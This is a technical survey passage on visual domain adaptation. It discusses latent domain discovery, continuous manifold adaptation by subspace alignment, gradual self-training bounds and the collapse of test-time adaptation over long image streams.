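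The random and k-means figures come from a reply to reviewers on the NIPS review page for *Reshaping Visual Datasets for Domain Adaptation*. One reviewer objected to requiring the same category mix in every domain. For example, if the domains are poses, horses and cows both appear standing, but photos of sitting cows are much more common than photos of sitting horses. Hoffman's looser constraint requires each category to be present in every domain, but not in any particular proportion.

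In *Latent Domains Modeling for Visual Domain Adaptation* (2014), Xiong, McCloskey and colleagues ran Hoffman's code and found that a poor initial clustering could hurt the results. They also objected to modelling each domain as a Gaussian, a round cloud of points, because a domain could be a curved or flat sheet in feature space. For each image, their method estimates the directions in which neighbouring images of the same category vary, then clusters images with similar directions. Without target labels, average accuracy over three Office shifts was 25.99% with a single source domain, 26.75% with Hoffman's domains and 28.73% with theirs. When some target images were labelled in the shift from Bing to Caltech, both latent-domain methods beat a single transformation, which supports Hoffman's original result.

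*Hierarchical Adaptive Structural SVM for Domain Adaptation* (2014) made a third comparison, mixing three target domains and hiding their labels. Averaged over the four choices of source, accuracy was 48.5% with the target images pooled, 47.6% with the domains found by Hoffman's method, 50.9% with those found by Gong's and 50.4% with the true domains. Both discovery methods had to use predicted category labels, a harder setting than the one Hoffman and colleagues had designed for.

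Taken together, these comparisons suggest that dividing up a mixed dataset can help, but that the 2012 algorithm often divides it badly.

Mancini, Porzi and colleagues (2018), in *Boosting Domain Adaptation by Discovering Latent Domains*, moved the problem inside a deep network. A side branch estimates the probability wᵢₛ that image *i* belongs to domain *s*. Each alignment layer then replaces a feature value xᵢ with

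Σₛ wᵢₛ (xᵢ − μₛ) / √(σₛ² + ε),

where μₛ and σₛ² are the mean and variance of that feature in domain *s*, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This gives the domains similar feature distributions, and the network learns the memberships along with the classifier.

They list 83.9% accuracy for their method on Office, against 26.8% for Hoffman's and 28.7% for Xiong's. Most of that gap comes from the features, because Gong's method reaches 78.4% when given features from a deep network. Using the same network throughout gives a fairer test of the latent domains. On Office, accuracy was then 83.5% with one pooled source, 83.6% with discovered domains and 84.5% with the true ones. On PACS, a benchmark of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the figures were 84.2%, 85.3% and 85.7%. Discovery helped more on PACS, where the domains look very different.

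### Whether a cluster is a real condition

A cluster can be useful even if it doesn't match any condition the data's collectors had in mind. When Gong and colleagues mixed DSLR and Webcam images, their method seemed to separate keyboards by background, with grey in one group and white or wooden in the other, rather than by camera. Mancini and colleagues note that their network can predict domain memberships that "do not necessarily reflect the real ones" if this improves classification.

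The differences that clustering finds depend heavily on the features. In *What's in a Latent?*, Thomas and Ghadiyaram (2025) clustered images using features from several frozen networks and scored how well the clusters matched the known domains, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect match. On VLCS, which combines four older photo collections, features from the image generator DiT scored 0.58 and features from CLIP scored 0.01. On wildlife photos where each camera location is a domain, DiT scored only 0.22, while another generator, Stable Diffusion 2.1, scored 0.55. So if clustering finds no domains, the features may not represent the relevant difference.

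Giving a classifier these clusters as extra input raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 63.7% to 66.3%. That probably overstates the benefit, because Thomas and Ghadiyaram used test accuracy to choose the number of clusters and the better of the two generators for each benchmark.

Clusters can also change during training. *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* (2026) describes a method that finds the domains again after each pass through the data and matches them to the previous ones by overlap. This keeps the domain numbering consistent but doesn't show that the clusters correspond to real conditions.

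Other recent work looks directly for groups of images on which a model fails. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) defines an "error slice" as a coherent subset of the data on which a model consistently underperforms. Unlike a latent domain, an error slice can lie within a single category.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) use networks that first predict understandable concepts, such as a bird's size, and then use those to predict the category. They cluster only the misclassified images, according to the concepts most responsible for the errors. On four benchmarks with known failing groups, 78 to 100% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster, or slice, belonged to the true group, compared with at most 21% for k-means. As in 2012, plain clustering of features did badly and extra labels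 helped, though here somebody has to supply the concepts. Konforti and colleagues also warn that some slices reflect noise rather than a systematic failure.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, describe a check for this problem in language models. They take a yes-or-no property of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and measure how much the error rate differs between questions with and without it. They then shuffle the labels to see how large a difference arises by chance, and require any pattern that exceeds chance to appear again in separate questions. The check confirmed six patterns in a test with a built-in difficulty, and none on two public benchmarks. But in simulations with similar sample sizes, it detected a real 15-point difference less than 10% of the time, so finding nothing is weak evidence that a model has no systematic failures.

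*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two features that match the label 75% and 85% of the time. The data could come from two environments where the first feature matches 75% of the time in both, while the second matches 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. It could also come from two environments where the second feature matches 85% of the time in both, while the first matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Once the environments are mixed, both cases produce exactly the same data, so no algorithm can tell from the features and labels alone which feature to trust in a new environment, however much data it has.

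Lin and colleagues showed the consequences with coloured digits. A method that infers the environments scored 67.2% when shape was the stable feature, but 17.8% when colour was. A method given the true environments scored 66.4% and 84.7% in the same two cases. Lin and colleagues suggest using extra information, such as the time or place of each observation, and prove conditions under which it is enough to identify the stable features. Photographs often carry such information, but the methods of Hoffman, Gong and Xiong use only image features and category labels.

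## Adapting to a domain that keeps changing

Dividing a dataset into latent domains still assumes a fixed number of domains with boundaries between them. Images from a traffic camera don't fit that assumption, because the light changes slightly from one frame to the next, and fog or snow can come and go. In their 2014 paper on evolving domains, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR, Hoffman and colleagues allow every target image to come from a different distribution.

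All the labelled images are collected beforehand. Unlabelled target images then arrive one at a time, and the classifier must categorize each one before seeing the next. In online learning, data also arrives in sequence, but the learner gets the correct answer after each prediction and can correct itself. Some earlier adaptation methods handled unlabelled streams, but they assumed a single fixed target, such as one new speaker or one new email user.

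Another option is to cut the stream into windows and treat each as a fixed domain. A long window could mix sunshine with a snowstorm, and adaptation can't start until the first window has enough images. Hoffman and colleagues tried windows of various sizes, but none was competitive with their method, Continuous Manifold Adaptation (CMA).

### Two ways to align subspaces

CMA describes each domain by a subspace, a small set of directions that captures most of the variation in its features. A feature list may have 512 numbers, but the subspace has far fewer directions, which principal component analysis can find. The columns of the matrix U are the *d* source directions, and the columns of P are the *d* target directions. Within each matrix, the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other.

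The set of all *d*-dimensional subspaces of a feature space is a Grassmann manifold, on which each subspace is a single point. The simplest case is the set of lines through the origin of a plane, where the distance between two lines is the angle between them. Two larger subspaces have *d* such angles between them, each from 0 to 90 degrees. A slowly changing domain traces a continuous path on the manifold.

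CMA can use either of two existing alignment methods. Fernando, Habrard and colleagues (2013), in *Unsupervised Visual Domain Adaptation Using Subspace Alignment*, look for the matrix M that brings UM as close as possible to P. The answer is M = UᵀP, which needs no iterative search. The similarity between a source image x and a target image z is then xᵀWz, with

W = UUᵀPPᵀ.

The other method is the geodesic flow kernel (GFK), from Gong, Shi and colleagues (2012), in *Geodesic Flow Kernel for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*. It follows the shortest path φ on the manifold, from φ(0) = U to φ(1) = P, and averages the dot products of x and z in every subspace along the way:

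W = ∫₀¹ φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ ds.

This integral has a closed form, so there is no need to choose which intermediate subspaces to sample. Gong and colleagues reason that a comparison across the whole path should be insensitive to the peculiarities of either end.

### The CMA loop

Both methods need P, and in an evolving domain P is different at every step. CMA therefore estimates the current subspace Pₜ and the alignment together, by minimising

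r(Pₜ₋₁, Pₜ) + ‖zₜ − PₜPₜᵀzₜ‖² + ψ(UAₜ, PₜBₜ),

where the columns of Pₜ must stay perpendicular and of length 1. The first term penalises a subspace that differs from the previous one. The second is the reconstruction error, the part of the new image that lies outside the subspace. The third is the distance between the two subspaces after the matrices Aₜ and Bₜ have aligned them.

The smoothness term is essential because one image says almost nothing about a subspace. Without it, any subspace containing zₜ would have zero reconstruction error. The problem isn't convex, so CMA handles its parts in turn:

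1. Receive the image zₜ.
2. Update Pₜ with an incremental form of principal component analysis, which trades a smaller reconstruction error against a larger change in the subspace.
3. Hold Pₜ fixed and compute Wₜ by subspace alignment or GFK.
4. Classify zₜ by its similarity xᵀWₜzₜ to the labelled source images.

Steps 2 and 3 never use the predicted categories, so a wrong prediction can't distort the subspace. But CMA doesn't track how each category moves, which limits the kinds of drift it can follow.

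### A two-dimensional example

If the source line has direction U = (1, 0) and the target line has direction P = (0.866, 0.5), the angle between them is 30 degrees. An image that lies 2 units along P, with 1 unit of noise in the perpendicular direction (−0.5, 0.866), has features z = (1.23, 1.87).

The plain dot product of z with the source point (1, 0) is 1.23. Subspace alignment first projects z onto P, which removes the noise and leaves (1.73, 1). The similarity is then 1.73, the same as the plain dot product without noise. GFK gives 1.57, compared with 1.82 without noise, so here it removes half of the noise's effect.

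The subspace alignment kernel is the dot product of UUᵀx, the projection of x onto the source subspace, and PPᵀz, the projection of z onto the target subspace. If both points already lie in their subspaces, the projections change nothing and the kernel equals xᵀz. So despite its name, the method does not turn the target images back towards the source, and for a classifier that uses only dot products, such as a linear SVM, any improvement must come from discarding what lies outside the subspaces.

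*Subspace Distribution Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun and Saenko, 2015) points out another limitation of both kernels. Even after alignment, images can be more spread out along a given direction in one domain than in the other, so some target images can fall on the wrong side of a boundary learned from the source. Sun and Saenko correct this by also matching the two domains' variances.

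Now suppose the categories rotate with the subspace by one degree per image, with mugs on the positive side of the line and staplers on the negative side. At an angle of θ, the similarity between a source mug and a target mug, each 1 unit from the origin, is cos θ. It reaches zero after 90 images and then becomes negative, so the classifier starts to misclassify mugs as staplers. With GFK, the similarity jumps from 0.32 to −0.32 at 90 degrees, because the shortest path to the target line then runs in the opposite direction.

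CMA could make these mistakes even if it tracked the line perfectly throughout, so slow drift alone does not guarantee correct classification. After a rotation of 180 degrees, the categories have swapped places, but the unlabelled images can look just as they did at the start, so neither CMA nor CORAL can detect the swap. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) states more generally that, without labels, one can detect a change in the features, but not a change only in how features relate to labels. Following the mugs from one image to the next could still show which side they were on, but CMA compares each new subspace directly with the original one.

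### Traffic and cars

The first experiment used a fixed camera that photographed a road intersection every three minutes. The task was to decide whether each image showed a car in or approaching the intersection. Hoffman and colleagues trained on 50 consecutive labelled images, covering two and a half hours, and tested on the next 24 hours (480 images) and the next five days (2,400 images). The images were so coarse that a standard car detector found no cars in the first 50, so the classifier used features of the whole scene, mainly a 512-number description called GIST.

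The second experiment used photographs of cars and trucks grouped by year of manufacture, with 30 to 40 images per year. Training used vehicles made from 1950 to 1954, and images of later vehicles then arrived in order of year, up to 2000. DeCAF features, taken from a deep network trained on ImageNet, worked best here.

The table gives average precision for the traffic images and accuracy for the vehicles, both in per cent. The CMA column shows results with subspace alignment; those with GFK were similar.

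| Test | Classifier | Unadapted | CMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, 24 hours | SVM | 74.4 ± 3.0 | 78.5 ± 3.1 |
| Traffic, 24 hours | Nearest neighbour | 76.3 ± 3.0 | 78.7 ± 1.7 |
| Traffic, 5 days | SVM | 80.4 ± 0.6 | 84.3 ± 1.4 |
| Traffic, 5 days | Nearest neighbour | 71.2 ± 5.7 | 78.6 ± 3.3 |
| Cars and trucks | SVM | 85.9 ± 0.4 | 89.7 ± 0.1 |
| Cars and trucks | Nearest neighbour | 84.6 ± 0.7 | 82.0 ± 0.6 |

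Adaptation improved the SVM by about four points in all three tests. The ranges overlap for the first 24 hours of traffic but not for the five days, so the longer test is better evidence, though it covers only one camera for less than a week. The unadapted SVM scored higher over the five days than over the first 24 hours, so its performance did not simply get worse with time.

Over 24 hours, with an SVM and subspace alignment, CMA scored 78.5%, slightly higher than batch adaptation, which has all the test images available at once. Batch adaptation scored 76.4% when it treated the images as one domain and 77.6% when it first clustered them into several. These results show that CMA loses little accuracy by seeing the images one at a time. They only suggest that following the drift is better than treating the target as fixed, because CMA's lead is smaller than its error range.

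Hoffman and colleagues write that CMA improved traffic classification "regardless of feature choice", but their table has four exceptions among 16 comparisons. All four used features computed after subtracting the static background, and the researchers describe these features as too noisy to be useful.

On the vehicles, nearest-neighbour accuracy fell with DeCAF and did not improve noticeably with any other features. Hoffman and colleagues don't discuss this. One possible reason is that the nearest-neighbour form of subspace alignment in *Subspace Alignment For Domain Adaptation* (Fernando, Habrard and colleagues, 2014) shrinks source points along directions that have turned but does not shrink target points, which distorts the distances between source and target points.

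CMA also has no special treatment for sudden changes, such as the camera's switch to infrared at night. Its smoothness term assumes they don't happen. Hoffman and colleagues left them to future work and suggested that an algorithm might detect a sudden change and request a few labels at that point.

### Adapting the network in stages

Hoffman returned to the problem with Andreea Bobu, Eric Tzeng and Darrell in a workshop paper, *Adapting to Continuously Shifting Domains* (Bobu, Tzeng and colleagues, 2018). They adapt a deep network from the source to the most similar target domain, then adapt the result to the next one. This makes each step smaller, but the network can forget earlier conditions as it adjusts to new ones. To prevent that, they save the network's scores for a few images from each stage and penalise later versions for changing them, a technique called replay.

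They tested this on handwritten digits, rotated in seven steps of 45 degrees. Only the upright digits had labels. Without replay, the final network classified 96.0% of digits correctly at the last rotation but only 15.1% at the first one after upright. Its average over all eight angles was 45.7%, barely above the unadapted network's 43.0%. The manuscript gives an average of 90.4% with replay, although the eight figures in its table average 87.2%. With either average, most of the improvement over the unadapted network came from replay. Replay would also matter for a traffic camera, because night and snow recur.

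### What theory says about gradual drift

*Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) gave the first theoretical account of when gradual change helps. It analyses gradual self-training, in which a classifier labels the next batch of images, a new classifier trains on those labels, and the process repeats. Unlike CMA, this method carries category labels from each step to the next.

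Their main result for linear classifiers assumes that:

- at every step, some linear classifier separates the categories well, with a margin of 1/R around its boundary;
- within each category, no point moves further than ρ in one step, and ρ is smaller than the margin;
- the proportion of each category stays the same.

Most points then stay on the correct side of the old boundary, so most of the new labels are right. If the source classifier has a loss of α₀, the loss after *T* steps is at most

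β^(T+1) (α₀ + sampling error), where β = 2 / (1 − ρR).

The sampling error shrinks as the number of unlabelled images per step grows. But β is at least 2, so over ten steps the bound multiplies the starting loss, α₀, by at least 2,048. The loss can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative after ten steps only if α₀ is below about 0.05%. Kumar and colleagues construct cases where the actual loss grows exponentially, even with unlimited unlabelled data. In these cases, a starting loss of 1% can reach 50% within 14 steps.

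They also show that a classifier with no errors on the source can get everything wrong after two steps, and that self-training directly on the final domain doesn't help. Gradual self-training makes no errors if the categories stay perfectly separable and unlabelled data is unlimited. They prove a stronger result for two round Gaussian clouds, but must assume that the categories stay far enough apart relative to each step. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the two categories had stayed the same or swapped, much as in the example of the mugs and staplers.

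In their experiments, gradual self-training reached 87.9% accuracy on digits rotated gradually from upright to 60 degrees, compared with 33.0% for self-training on the final angles alone. On Portraits, a set of American yearbook photographs labelled by gender, the source classifier trained on pictures from 1905 to 1935 was 75.3% accurate on pictures from around 1970. Direct self-training raised this to 76.9%, and gradual self-training raised it to 83.8%.

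The individual images have to change gradually for this to work. When Kumar and colleagues used only upright and fully rotated digits and slowly increased the share of rotated ones, accuracy was only 33.5%. Some real drift may also come from a changing mix of images, for instance when a new vehicle design replaces an old one on the road.

He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a bound that grows much more slowly:

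ε₀ + O(TΔ + T/√n) + Õ(1/√(nT)).

Here ε₀ is the source error, *n* is the number of unlabelled images per step, and Δ is the average distance between consecutive distributions, so TΔ is the total length of the path. The difference from the exponential result seems to come from the labels. Kumar and colleagues round the classifier's outputs to +1 or −1 because a classifier trained to match its own unrounded outputs may never change, while He and colleagues analyse training on the unrounded outputs.

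The slower growth doesn't show that adapting a classifier is better than leaving it unchanged. Another of He and colleagues' results limits how much worse any unchanged classifier can perform on one distribution than on another, in proportion to the distance between them. The direct distance from the first distribution to the last is never longer than the path through the intermediate ones, so a classifier that never adapts has a bound of the same form, without the sampling terms. The evidence that gradual adaptation helps comes more from experiments, where results have continued to improve. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports 97.0% accuracy on rotated digits and 87.6% on Portraits.

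### How adaptation deteriorates over long streams

The closest current equivalent of the 2014 problem is test-time adaptation, in which a trained network keeps updating on the unlabelled images it receives, usually without access to its original training data. Many methods train the network on its own predictions, so mistakes can become training labels and cause more mistakes.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, use the example of a surveillance camera where the same lighting conditions recur every day. They simulated this by running the adaptation method RoTTA on the same corrupted images 20 times. It helped on the first few passes, but its error rate then rose above that of the unadapted network. They define collapse as when a network stops predicting some categories that still occur.

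They explain the process with two Gaussian categories. The classifier labels new points and moves its estimate of each category's mean towards the points it assigned to that category. If it keeps assigning some points from the second category to the first, the first mean drifts towards the second category. With enough errors over a long enough period, the first category ends up covering all the data, even if the true categories never move.

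A model that keeps adapting can collapse even when the domain changes smoothly. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compared 13 existing methods and combinations of methods on long streams of images in which one kind of corruption fades out as another fades in. On the easiest streams, the unadapted network had an accuracy of 33.9%, and four of the 13 did worse, two of them scoring below 3%. On the hardest streams, the unadapted network's accuracy was 1.3%, and seven of the 13 did worse.

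A common safeguard is to train a "student" copy of the network on labels from a "teacher" copy, whose weights are a running average of the student's. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, found that this only delays the problem. With one training objective, accuracy on a standard set of corrupted ImageNet pictures was 27.3% after one pass but averaged 7.9% over 20 passes, compared with 18.0% without adaptation. When they never updated the teacher, the 20-pass average was 31.3%. CMA similarly keeps its source subspace and labelled images fixed.

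*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), however, reports no collapse for three methods over 256 batches of small corrupted images, and one method did slightly better when a corruption returned. But 256 batches is a short run for detecting collapse. *RDumb* (2023), which cites Bobu and colleagues' paper, proposed restoring the original network at fixed intervals, typically every 1,000 batches, so a 256-batch run would end before the first reset.

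Resetting on a fixed schedule also discards useful things the network has learned. Lim and colleagues instead reset when predictions become unusually concentrated on a few categories, and restore only the layers nearest the output if the problem looks mild. Adding this to the strongest existing method raised accuracy on the hardest streams from 12.5% to 22.2%. Without labels, they can't tell whether the network is collapsing or the images really come from only a few categories. This mattered little in their tests, because even unnecessary resets tended to improve accuracy.
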